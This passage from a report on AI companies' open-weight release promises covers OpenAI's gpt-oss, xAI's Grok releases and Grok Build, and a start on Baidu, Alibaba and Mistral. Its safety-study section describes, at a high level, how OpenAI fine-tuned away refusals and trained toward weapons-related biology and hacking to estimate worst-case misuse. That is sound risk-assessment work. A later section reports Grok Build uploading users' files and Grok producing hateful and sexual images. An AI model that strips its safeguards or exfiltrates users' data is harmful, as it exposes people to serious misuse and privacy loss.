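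When Altman next raised the subject, on 18 February, he asked users of X whether OpenAI's "next open source project" should be an "o3-mini level model that is pretty small" or "the best phone-sized model we can do". OpenAI was then selling o3-mini, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The first option was for a new model as strong as o3-mini, not o3-mini itself. That option was ahead with about 12 hours of voting left, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025).

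On 31 March, Altman promised that OpenAI would release "a powerful new open-weight language model with reasoning" "in the coming months", VentureBeat reported. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave the same time span. OpenAI was still developing the model and used a form on its website to ask developers what they wanted from it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025). The promise was therefore riskier than xAI's promise to release Grok-1, a finished model, within a week.

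### Why OpenAI changed course

DeepSeek's success is the obvious explanation for OpenAI's change in priorities, and Altman's remarks support it. In the Reddit session he called R1 "a very good model" and said OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Two months later he said that releasing an open-weight model, which had not been a priority, now "feels important to do".

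Altman had proposed an open model as early as 1 October 2022, when he told OpenAI's board by email that he would like to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the email, which came to light in *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI released no such model at the time. By 2025 Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all published strong models, so OpenAI was too late to discourage them and could only compete for the same users.

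Potential users of OpenAI's open-weight model included businesses that the company could not otherwise serve. Lightcap's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), mentioned start-ups and developers who wanted to fine-tune a model for a special task, run it on their own premises or keep full control of their data. In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025), Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, gave similar examples, such as a financial firm that won't send customer data to an outside cloud. Altman also mocked Meta's Llama licence, posting that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users.

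Goldman also pointed out that an open model from OpenAI must not compete with the company's paid ones. Rao expected OpenAI to choose a model that was big, but not too big. A retired flagship might also have met that condition, but neither Altman nor Lightcap proposed one in their announcements.

### Two postponements

In April, people familiar with the project told TechCrunch that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, was leading the work, which was at a very early stage (*OpenAI seeks to make its upcoming ‘open’ AI model best-in-class*, 2025). They said the company was aiming for an early summer release, wanted the model to beat other open reasoning models on benchmarks, and was considering a licence with few restrictions.

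OpenAI had planned to release the model before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June Altman postponed it, telling users to "expect it later this summer but not june" in a post that Tech Edition's *OpenAI delays the release of new open model until later this summer* (2025) reproduces. He said the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing" that would be worth the wait. He did not say what it was, and a month later BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025) noted that he still hadn't.

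By 10 July the press expected a launch the following week. Late on Friday 11 July, US time, Altman confirmed that OpenAI had cancelled a launch planned for then. He wrote that OpenAI needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and was "not yet sure how long it will take us". He added that once weights are out "they can't be pulled back". Clark called the model phenomenal but said OpenAI's bar for an open release was high because "this one can't be deprecated" (retired), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

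| Date in 2025 | OpenAI's wording | Kind of statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | "considering doing more of it" | Statement of hope | No retired model published |
| 31 March | "in the coming months" | Loosely dated promise | Release after 127 days |
| 10 June | "later this summer but not june" | Promise dated by season | Release within the summer |
| 11 July | "not yet sure how long it will take us" | Postponement without a date | Release after 25 days |

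Whether OpenAI was late depends on which of these statements counts as the promise. Four months is a fair reading of "the coming months", and 5 August is well within "later this summer". June seems to have been an internal target that the public learned about mostly from unnamed sources and from Altman's post abandoning it. The model came out 36 days after the end of June and about three weeks after the planned mid-July launch, which Altman confirmed only when he announced its cancellation.

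### What OpenAI released

Both gpt-oss models have the mixture-of-experts design that xAI used for Grok-1, but with many more and much smaller sub-networks. In each layer of the larger model, a component called a router scores 128 experts for the token the model is working on. The model runs only the four with the highest scores and combines their outputs, giving more weight to those that scored higher. It therefore uses about 4% of its parameters for any one token, which keeps it fast. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these specifications:

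| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Memory needed | 80 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |

OpenAI quantised the larger model before release so that it fits on a single processor. The experts hold 114.7 billion of its parameters, which at the usual 16 bits each would fill about 229 gigabytes, or three of the largest processors that most start-ups rent. OpenAI stored them at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the total to 61 gigabytes. The smaller model runs on a good laptop, roughly as Altman had proposed to the board in 2022, and is far more capable than GPT-3.

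The models process and generate only text. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI directed developers who needed image support or built-in tools to its paid API. It released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy. OpenAI described the training data only as trillions of tokens of mostly English text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, so the models are open-weight but not open source.

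*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports an argument that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, made before the release. He said OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components so that nobody could learn from the weights how its paid models work. The model card is consistent with this view, since in it OpenAI attributes nearly every part of the architecture to published research. The main things OpenAI withheld were the training recipe and the data.

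*The Re-Opening of OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the new models with the ones OpenAI was selling. The table combines its figures with those in the model card. All are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks, with the gpt-oss models at their highest reasoning setting for the first four tests. The article swaps the customer service scores of o4-mini and o3, so the table switches them back to fit the claim in OpenAI's announcement that gpt-oss-120b at least matched o4-mini at using tools.

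| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, with tools (AIME 2024) | 96.6 | 96.0 | – | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau-Bench Retail) | 67.8 | 54.8 | – | 65.6 | 70.4 |
| Knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU) | 81.3 | 75.7 | 80.7 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
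| Short factual questions, no web access (SimpleQA) | 16.8 | 6.7 | – | 23.4 | – |

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was close to o4-mini, a small paid model, and clearly behind o3 on science and languages. OpenAI's announcement claimed that gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini at competition mathematics, but o4-mini scored higher on the mathematics test above. The models were weakest at recalling facts. On questions about public figures, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI said this was because smaller models know less about the world.

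OpenAI did not publish a comparison with Chinese open models and told reporters that others could run one. DeepSeek's latest R1 scored 81.3% on the science test, slightly above gpt-oss-120b, and 63.9% on the customer service test, slightly below it. OpenAI therefore only partly met its aim, reported in April, of topping every other open reasoning model, though gpt-oss-120b is far smaller than R1 and cheaper to run.

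Both models were new, rather than retired flagships or renamed older products. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for the release, using 2.1 million hours of processor time, and then put it through a process similar to the one it had used for o4-mini. OpenAI had not previously sold access to the model, so its lag was zero. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after the release, on 7 August, so the paid models in the table were about to be superseded when it compared gpt-oss with them. o3-mini, which Altman had used as the point of comparison in his poll, stayed closed.

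### The safety study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if an attacker retrained it. Developers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but that is of limited use when users can retrain the model. OpenAI assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and could retrain an existing model but not build one this good from scratch.

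To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at weapons-related biology, using a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking exercises. They didn't train a version for AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be well short of a worrying level.

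The threshold was "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Neither retrained version reached High. The biology version performed about as well as o3 or worse, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below the threshold. The hacking version barely improved on the original, and no model OpenAI tested could break into any of five simulated networks unaided.

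OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers something they couldn't already download. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the retrained model scored about three to five points higher on average than DeepSeek's R1 with web access, which was then the strongest open model available for comparison. Then, while the study was still under way, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, and Alibaba published a new Qwen 3 model. OpenAI tested both and concluded that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. A June release would probably have slightly raised the biological abilities of open models, but by August gpt-oss was closer to matching what others had already published.

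If each developer reasons this way and asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small increases in risk can lead to a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach High. In July 2025, OpenAI had already begun treating ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High in biology.

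The study had other limits. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become, which makes its case for release somewhat stronger than the scores suggest. But OpenAI also used small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might do better. Filtering the training data seems to have given little protection. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, yet the model did no worse on biology tests than o4-mini, which had no such cut.

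Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. In response, OpenAI trained the biology version on more examples of finding errors in laboratory procedures, wrote a new test from procedures that aren't available online, and replaced an outdated virology test. It declined a request to repeat all the tests with more elaborate software around the model because it expected little gain. The reviewers could not stop the release, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged the result.

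### What probably caused the delay

The evidence that safety concerns caused the July delay is fairly good. Altman gave that reason at the time, and OpenAI later published a detailed study that includes tests it could only have run after Kimi K2 came out on 11 July. But SecureBio had finished its analysis before then, so OpenAI had done a substantial part of the work before it postponed the launch. OpenAI would have spent the extra weeks on follow-up comparisons and perhaps on the reviewers' requests. Safety does not explain the June postponement, for which Altman gave a different reason.

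Altman's statement is the only evidence that an unexpected research result caused the delay. Neither the announcement nor the model card identifies the result. The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI wanted to beat other open models and the models it released were strong for their size, but it is also flattering to OpenAI.

According to a rumour in July, OpenAI delayed the model because of a serious fault. Yuchen Jin, a developer, wrote on X that OpenAI had found "a big issue just before release" that Jin couldn't reveal, and Gizmodo (2025) speculated that OpenAI might be retraining the model. OpenAI had enough processors to start again, since 2.1 million processor hours over 25 days requires 3,500 processors. But full retraining is unlikely, because OpenAI ran its safety tests, including SecureBio's, on what it called a near-final version of the model, so such a version existed before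 the postponement. OpenAI could still have repaired something in the last stage of training.

Others suspected that OpenAI was afraid of looking weak beside its Chinese rivals. Kimi K2, with nearly a trillion parameters, came out on the day of the postponement. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, presented the delay as a sign of how hard it was for OpenAI to keep pace. On 30 July, after more Chinese releases, Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI wanted its model to be notably better than all of them. OpenAI had a motive to delay, but nobody has produced evidence that it delayed for this reason. Jin, who believed there was a fault, dismissed the Kimi theory and pointed out that OpenAI's model was much smaller. The delay of three and a half weeks was also too short to build a competitor to Kimi K2. The rival releases did affect the outcome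 by making it easier for OpenAI to argue that publishing gpt-oss added little risk.

OpenAI probably didn't delay gpt-oss so that it would come out alongside GPT-5, which launched two days later. It had planned to release gpt-oss in June and then in mid-July, several weeks before GPT-5, so it was evidently willing to release the model on its own. The timing was still commercially convenient, because an open model almost as good as o4-mini would take fewer customers from OpenAI once it had something better to sell.

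### OpenAI's open models since August 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two specialised models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort content according to a policy the user writes. OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by December 2026, or to have promised one by a given date. Its listed releases between late September and early November 2026 included several GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no open-weight model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used gpt-oss-120b to show how fast the company's new chip was. Open weights suit that purpose because other chipmakers can run the same model and compare.

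Meanwhile, Chinese open models kept getting larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and generally beats GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own tests. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded that it seemed to be a very good model. But he warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Ball was writing on X, not announcing a policy, but his post contrasts with Altman's worry about being on the wrong side of history and gives little reason to expect OpenAI to publish a model as large as K3.

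Some users have asked OpenAI for the weights of retired models, especially GPT-4o, but the company does not appear to have agreed to publish GPT-4o or any other former flagship. In January 2025, Weil said only that OpenAI was considering more releases, and every later commitment concerned a new model.

OpenAI has more reason to be reluctant about publishing GPT-4o's weights than it had with gpt-oss. If Patel is right that OpenAI kept its private designs out of gpt-oss, publishing GPT-4o would reveal some of those designs. OpenAI also withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update, which it could not have done if the weights had been public. And a small new model can be more useful to most developers than a large old one. But gpt-oss would not satisfy someone who wants GPT-4o in particular, because it has different weights and behaves differently.

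## xAI's promises to release older Grok models, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI published models it had built to give away, but xAI went further and promised to publish its former flagships as newer models replaced them. It has done so once, with Grok 2 in August 2025. On the day of that release, Elon Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. As of 5 December 2026, more than fifteen months later, Grok 3 still appears to be closed.

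| Date | What Musk said | Kind of statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI will open Grok 2 once Grok 3 is "mature and stable" | Conditional promise | Released in August 2025 |
| Early August 2025 | xAI will open Grok 2 "next week" | Dated promise | Released on 23 August, about a week late |
| 23 August 2025 | Grok 3 will be open "in about 6 months" | Loosely dated promise | No sign of a release by 5 December 2026 |
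| 8 February 2026 | "Yes", when asked about opening Grok 3 | Confirmation without a new date | As above |
| 30 April 2026 | "No, but it will", when asked if advanced versions of Grok are open | Statement of hope | As above |
| 14 July 2026 | xAI will open the code of Grok Build after a security audit | Conditional promise | Released by 15 July |

### A rule with two conditions

At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said xAI's "general approach" was to open-source the last version of Grok "when the next version is fully out". He said xAI would open-source Grok 2 once Grok 3 was "mature and stable, which is probably within a few months", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI’s Grok 3*. A week earlier, he and other investors had offered to buy OpenAI, whose board rejected the offer. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* described the plan for Grok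 2 as partly a deliberate contrast with OpenAI, whose most powerful models were closed.

Musk's two sentences set different conditions. Grok 3 could be considered "fully out" at launch or only some time later, because xAI released it in stages. On launch day, xAI offered it to subscribers of X's Premium+ plan and was starting a separate subscription for its own app and website, but a voice mode was still to come. "Mature and stable" is even harder to check, because Musk named no test for it, such as a number of weeks without a serious fault. The "few months" was his guess at how long this would take, so if Grok 3 took longer, xAI could keep Grok 2 closed without breaking its word.

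When a company ties an older model's release to the launch of its successor, any delay to the successor also delays that release. Grok 3 was originally due in 2024 and missed that date. If Musk had announced the rule before then, the delay would also have pushed back the release of Grok 2, which still would not have counted as late.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. After that, it couldn't easily argue that Grok 3, the model it had replaced, was still too new to count as out. By this measure, Grok 2 was due by July 2025 at the latest. xAI published it about six weeks after the Grok 4 launch, so it followed the rule loosely.

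TechRadar also said such a rule might suit xAI. The company could keep its best product exclusive, while releasing the older one could earn goodwill, attract free improvements from outside developers and perhaps bring in subscribers.

### Grok 2 comes out as Grok 2.5

By August 2025 Grok 2 was two generations old and still closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, and soon afterwards Musk wrote on X that it was "high time we open sourced Grok 2" and that xAI would "make it happen next week". He said the delay was because the company had been "fighting fires and burning the 4am oil nonstop", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says xAI Will Open Source Grok 2 Chatbot*.

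The week Musk named ended on Sunday 17 August, and xAI published the weights on Hugging Face six days later, on Saturday 23 August. The next day, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said that China's open models had put pressure on American companies to follow suit, Jiang reported in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Neither is a neutral observer, because Zhou's company develops its own AI and Jiang's newspaper belongs to Alibaba. Still, the timing is consistent with Zhou's claim, because xAI had released nothing under Musk's rule for almost six months, and Musk set a date only after OpenAI, under pressure from DeepSeek, had released its own open models.

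Musk had promised Grok 2, but he announced the release as Grok 2.5, "our best model last year" (post reproduced in Çıtak, 2025, *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*). On its download page, xAI calls it Grok 2, "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024". Neither the post nor the page explains the different names. The files may contain a later update of the model that xAI launched in August 2024, in which case people received a slightly better model than Musk had promised. Either way, xAI released the files at most about a year after the model's launch.

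The release consists of 42 files totalling about 500 gigabytes, which would take around 11 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. Dell's catalogue of Hugging Face models lists the model at 269.5 billion parameters, which would fill 539 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, close to xAI's figure. xAI's command for running the model quantises it to one byte per parameter and splits it across eight processors. Each processor has to hold about 34 gigabytes of weights plus some working memory, so xAI asks for eight processors with more than 40 gigabytes each.

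Few people have used the release. In August 2026 the download page showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month, while gpt-oss-120b was getting more than three million. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered Grok 2, although 92 people had asked for it, so anyone who wanted to try the model had to find their own server. Dell has since marked it as deprecated in its catalogue. The comparison with gpt-oss is a little unfair, because OpenAI designed that model to run on a single processor, but it suggests there is little demand for a large model that its maker has already replaced twice.

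Researchers also received less than the phrase "open source" suggests. xAI published only the chat version of Grok 2, without the base model, training code or data, and the European Open Source AI Index found no technical paper or datasheet. For Grok-1, xAI had published only the base model. Anyone with the right hardware can chat with Grok 2 straight away, but researchers can't study what the model knew before xAI trained it to behave like an assistant.

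### A narrower licence

xAI had released Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence. For Grok 2 it wrote its own, which xAI last updated on 4 November 2025.

| | Grok-1 (Apache 2.0) | Grok 2 (xAI's licence) |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer revoke it? | No | Yes |
| Commercial use | No limits | Only within xAI's acceptable use policy |
| Training other general-purpose AI models | Allowed | Banned, except for modified versions of xAI's own models |
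| Credit when passing it on | Keep the existing notices | Also display "Powered by xAI" prominently |
| Suing over rights in the model | Ends the patent licence | Ends the whole licence |

A business may sell products built on Grok 2 as long as it and its affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy. The licence summarises this policy as obeying the law, not harming people or property, respecting guardrails and not misleading anyone. The full policy is a page on xAI's website, so xAI may be able to change what commercial users can do by editing it. A business that loses its licence must stop using the model and delete every copy, including any version it has fine-tuned.

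The ban on training other models covers Grok 2's outputs as well as its weights. A start-up would break it by having Grok 2 write 10,000 sample customer conversations and training its own small language model on them. Yet xAI states in a later clause that the agreement does not restrict any use of the outputs. A court might reconcile the two clauses, but a cautious company would have to follow the stricter one.

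*No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell* gives this ban as the reason for its title. It also quotes the licence as it stood in August 2025, when the exception for fine-tuning covered only "Grok 2". By November, xAI had replaced "Grok 2" with "xAI Materials" and named the document the xAI Community License Agreement. The broader wording would let xAI use the same licence for later models. xAI may have been preparing to release Grok 3, though a lawyer tidying up the text might have made the same change.

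Other terms protect xAI from legal claims. Users are responsible for clearing any copyrights in the model, and xAI limits its total liability to $100. Anyone who sues over copyright or patents in the model loses the right to use it, unless the other side sued first. For example, a newspaper that runs Grok 2 would have to delete it before suing xAI for training on its articles.

xAI published Grok 2, as Musk had promised, a few days after the week he named. He hadn't specified a licence, so the release's narrower terms don't make the promise only partly kept.

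### Grok 3 and the six-month date

In his post about Grok 2.5, Musk also wrote that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months". Six months from 23 August 2025 is 23 February 2026, though "about" allows a few more weeks. Some reports treated this estimate as a deadline. Jiang, for example, wrote that xAI would open Grok 3 "within the next six months". Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself* advised taking the date "with a grain of salt", given Musk's record with other timelines.

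The date was easier to check than the rule from February 2025, because outsiders didn't have to decide whether a product was stable. It also gave xAI more time. Grok 4 had been on sale since July, so if "fully out" in the rule meant launched, Grok 3 was already due when Musk promised it for the following February.

On Sunday 8 February 2026, about two weeks before the promised date, Musk answered "Yes" when someone on X asked about making Grok 3 openly available. He repeated the promise without adding a date, a licence or a list of what xAI would release. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) wrongly reported that this "fulfills a pledge" from the previous August, though xAI had not published any files. The article also says that xAI opens each model after newer versions stabilise, but only Grok 2 fits this pattern. xAI published Grok-1, which the article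 gives as an example, before launching a successor.

The six months ended on 23 February 2026, and even a generous reading of "about" would extend the deadline only to the end of April. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarises a Reddit discussion in which users complained that the model was still unavailable. A summary of a forum thread is weak evidence, but the users were right about the date, and the summary was still online in July. In November, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was still urging Musk to open Grok. Delangue could have wanted a newer version, but a Grok 3 release would have been big news on Hugging Face, where xAI published Grok 2. Grok 3 was therefore very probably still closed in early December 2026, more than nine months after the six months ended.

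By this report's definitions, xAI's promise to release Grok 3 is overdue rather than superseded, because xAI doesn't appear to have offered a newer model's weights instead.

### "No, but it will"

Musk addressed the subject under oath on 30 April 2026, during his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to become a commercial business. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, tried to show that Musk hadn't held his own companies to the standard he wanted to impose on OpenAI.

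Savitt began with old emails about what OpenAI should make open source. In one, Musk had replied "yup" to the suggestion that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. Savitt then asked whether Musk had open-sourced xAI's advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to the live coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) adds that Savitt got Musk to confirm that xAI is a for-profit business.

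The first word of Musk's answer is the best evidence that xAI had missed the date. Savitt didn't name Grok 3 in his question, but Musk would have had every reason to mention it if xAI had published it in February or March. The rest of his answer was much weaker than his August 2025 post because he named no version or date, so xAI could satisfy it by publishing any advanced Grok at any time. Savitt doesn't appear to have asked about the six-month promise. Read literally, Musk's post was a promise to release a particular model at a particular time, and on the day he gave this answer, Microsoft's lawyer got him to acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant".

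Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, returned to the point during the company's closing argument. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that she asked the jury to consider why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit company if he really believed that advanced AI had to come from an open source non-profit. The jury sided with OpenAI. The verdict did not settle anything about Grok, because the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, and xAI had never promised the court that it would publish anything.

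### Grok Build and the code of X

Grok Build is a programming tool that runs in a terminal, a window where people type commands. It sends coding tasks to an AI model and carries out the edits and commands the model proposes. In July 2026, security researchers testing it found that it was also sending users' files to xAI. In one test on a 12-gigabyte project, the task required 192 kilobytes of data, but the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 27,800 times as much. The upload included the project's full history, which can still contain deleted passwords. *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported these figures and said that turning off the "improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads.

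One user said Grok Build had uploaded their password manager's database, documents and photos (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). On 14 July Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data, and to open-source Grok Build once xAI had audited the code for security holes. xAI released it by the next day under the Apache 2.0 licence. A day is very little time to audit 844,530 lines of code, so xAI had either started earlier or relied mostly on automated checks. In less than 20 hours, 12,100 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had marked the project as a favourite.

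The published code let outsiders check some of what xAI had told them. Willison found that parts of the upload code remained but returned a fixed error message. Huxiu noted that xAI had stopped the uploads with a switch on its own servers and could in theory turn them on again without changing the program on users' machines. Nobody outside the company could confirm that it had deleted the old data. The release contained only one snapshot of the code, with no record of how or why xAI had added the uploads.

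Musk also pledged that week to open-source the entire codebase of X, the social network xAI had bought in March 2025. Mullick (2026) linked this pledge to the same criticism in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*. xAI had already published X's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the posts users see, in late January 2026. Like Grok Build, X's codebase is separate from the weights of any Grok model, so publishing all of it would not bring Grok 3 closer to release.

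### Why code is easier to publish than weights

Grok Build and Grok 3 both fall under what Musk calls open source, but xAI gives up much less by publishing Grok Build. Users already had a working copy on their machines, in a form people can't easily read. The source code shows how the tool works, but the expensive part, the model that writes the code, stays on xAI's servers. People who download Grok Build may pay xAI for access to that model. They can also connect the tool to a different model, so xAI takes some commercial risk, but rivals had published similar tools. xAI had adapted parts of Grok Build from OpenAI's Codex and another open source project.

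The weights are the expensive part of Grok 3. xAI trained the model on about 200,000 processors, according to TechBriefly. Anyone with the weights could offer the same model without paying for that training. A licence could forbid this, but xAI would have to find violators and sue them.

A developer can also inspect code before publishing it. Engineers can search for passwords, remove sections they don't want to share and see which parts came from other projects. Grok Build includes a file that lists its borrowed components and their licences, but weights contain no such list. A model may have memorised private or copyrighted passages from its training data, and these are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. The developer has to look for them by prompting the model many times, and can't simply delete a passage it finds.

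Mistakes in code are also easier to fix after release. If someone finds a security hole in Grok Build, xAI can publish a corrected version that most people will want to install, whereas it could not recall the weights of Grok 3.

Size is a smaller obstacle. At an average of 40 characters per line, Grok Build's code would take up about 34 megabytes, while Grok 2 is nearly 15,000 times as large. Hugging Face routinely stores files of that size, but xAI also has to make sure that public software can run them. Its instructions for Grok 2 require a recent version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. Preparing the release therefore probably took some engineering work, but far less than nine months.

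xAI also had a more urgent reason to release Grok Build than Grok 3. Users were angry about what Grok Build did on their computers, and publishing the code let them check. Publishing the weights of Grok 3 would not have addressed that complaint. The July release shows that xAI can publish quickly when it wants to, but it is little evidence of how willing xAI is to publish a model.

### Possible reasons for the Grok 3 delay

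Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have explained publicly why Grok 3 is late, so every explanation relies on circumstantial evidence.

The timing makes the sale of xAI, and then of SpaceX shares, a plausible cause. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, three weeks before Grok 3 was due, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. In June SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for investors, put the offering at about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135 each, or $75 billion in total. A company about to raise that much money has a reason not to give away an asset or risk a new lawsuit.

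But nobody has produced evidence that the share sale caused the delay, and some facts count against that explanation. Musk answered "Yes" six days after the merger took effect, when he must have known about it. He also had little to fear from other shareholders, since the draft prospectus gave him about 82% of the votes after the sale. The merger did not complicate the licence either, because xAI can transfer it to a new owner. The share sale might explain a few months of caution, but if it were the only obstacle, xAI would have no reason to hold the model back after the sale.

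xAI's safety and legal problems are better documented than other possible reasons for the delay, but the evidence that they caused it is no stronger. In 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", which its developers blamed on outdated code. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Grok has also created sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. By February 2026, 37 US state attorneys general had started coordinated legal action against xAI over content moderation, California regulators had ordered it to fix its image features, and the European Commission had told X to preserve internal documents about its algorithms. A lawyer could reasonably advise xAI not to release a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

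However, xAI published Grok 2 only weeks after the MechaHitler episode, so embarrassment about Grok's behaviour did not stop it then. The complaints about images also seem less relevant to Grok 3, because xAI could publish the language model without its image generator, as it did with Grok 2. Copyright is a more plausible reason for the delay. People who have the weights can freely test whether a model repeats protected text, and xAI showed it was aware of this risk by making Grok 2 users responsible for clearing copyrights. xAI's training methods could also cause trouble. Reuters' *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* (2026) reported from the trial that Musk had used ChatGPT to train Grok. None of this shows that legal concerns delayed Grok 3, and most of it would apply to Grok 2 as well.

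Grok 3's commercial value is easier to connect to a delay. Musk called it "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2", and it still powered features on X in February 2026, according to TechBriefly. Publishing it would also reveal any parts of its design that xAI kept in later models. The ban on training in the Grok 2 licence shows that xAI worries about helping competitors. OpenAI's lawyer expressed the same concern at the trial, telling the jury that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to open source to avoid speeding up its competitors' progress.

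Musk knew how valuable Grok 3 was when he promised to release it, and its value has probably fallen since then, as xAI and others have launched stronger models. If commercial value explains the delay, something must have made xAI more protective of the model after August 2025. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that xAI kept using Grok 3 for longer than it expected, or that Musk promised the model without asking his engineers what they still needed it for.

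Low priority is the only explanation Musk himself has given for a late release, though he was explaining the delay of Grok 2, which he blamed on "fighting fires". xAI published that model about two and a half weeks after OpenAI's release had drawn attention to the delay. xAI's other releases also came in weeks when Musk had something to gain. He promised Grok-1 days after suing OpenAI for being closed, and Grok Build during a revolt by its users. On this view, xAI missed the 23 February 2026 date for Grok 3 because it had nothing to gain from publishing the model on that particular day.

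The trial is the main evidence against this view. In April, a lawyer challenged Musk in front of a jury over the release he had promised, and publishing Grok 3 beforehand would have given him a much better answer. If the release had required only a few days of neglected work, xAI would have had good reason to do it before the trial. xAI therefore probably had a reason to hold the model back, most likely commercial or legal, as well as more urgent things to do.

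## Promises by Baidu, Alibaba and Mistral in 2025

In the first half of 2025, when xAI had still not open-sourced Grok 2, three companies outside the United States also announced open releases. Baidu published its models on the day it had announced, but Alibaba did not publish either of the two models it had named. Mistral hinted that it would release a large open model within weeks and did so almost seven months later.

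| Date in 2025 | Company's wording | Models named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Baidu will "officially open source it from June 30" | The Ernie 4.5 series | Released on 30 June |
| 24 February | Alibaba has an open-source launch "planned soon" | QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max | Neither ever released |
| 7 May | Mistral is working on "something 'large' over the next few weeks" | None | Mistral Large 3 released on 2 December |

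### Baidu keeps to its date

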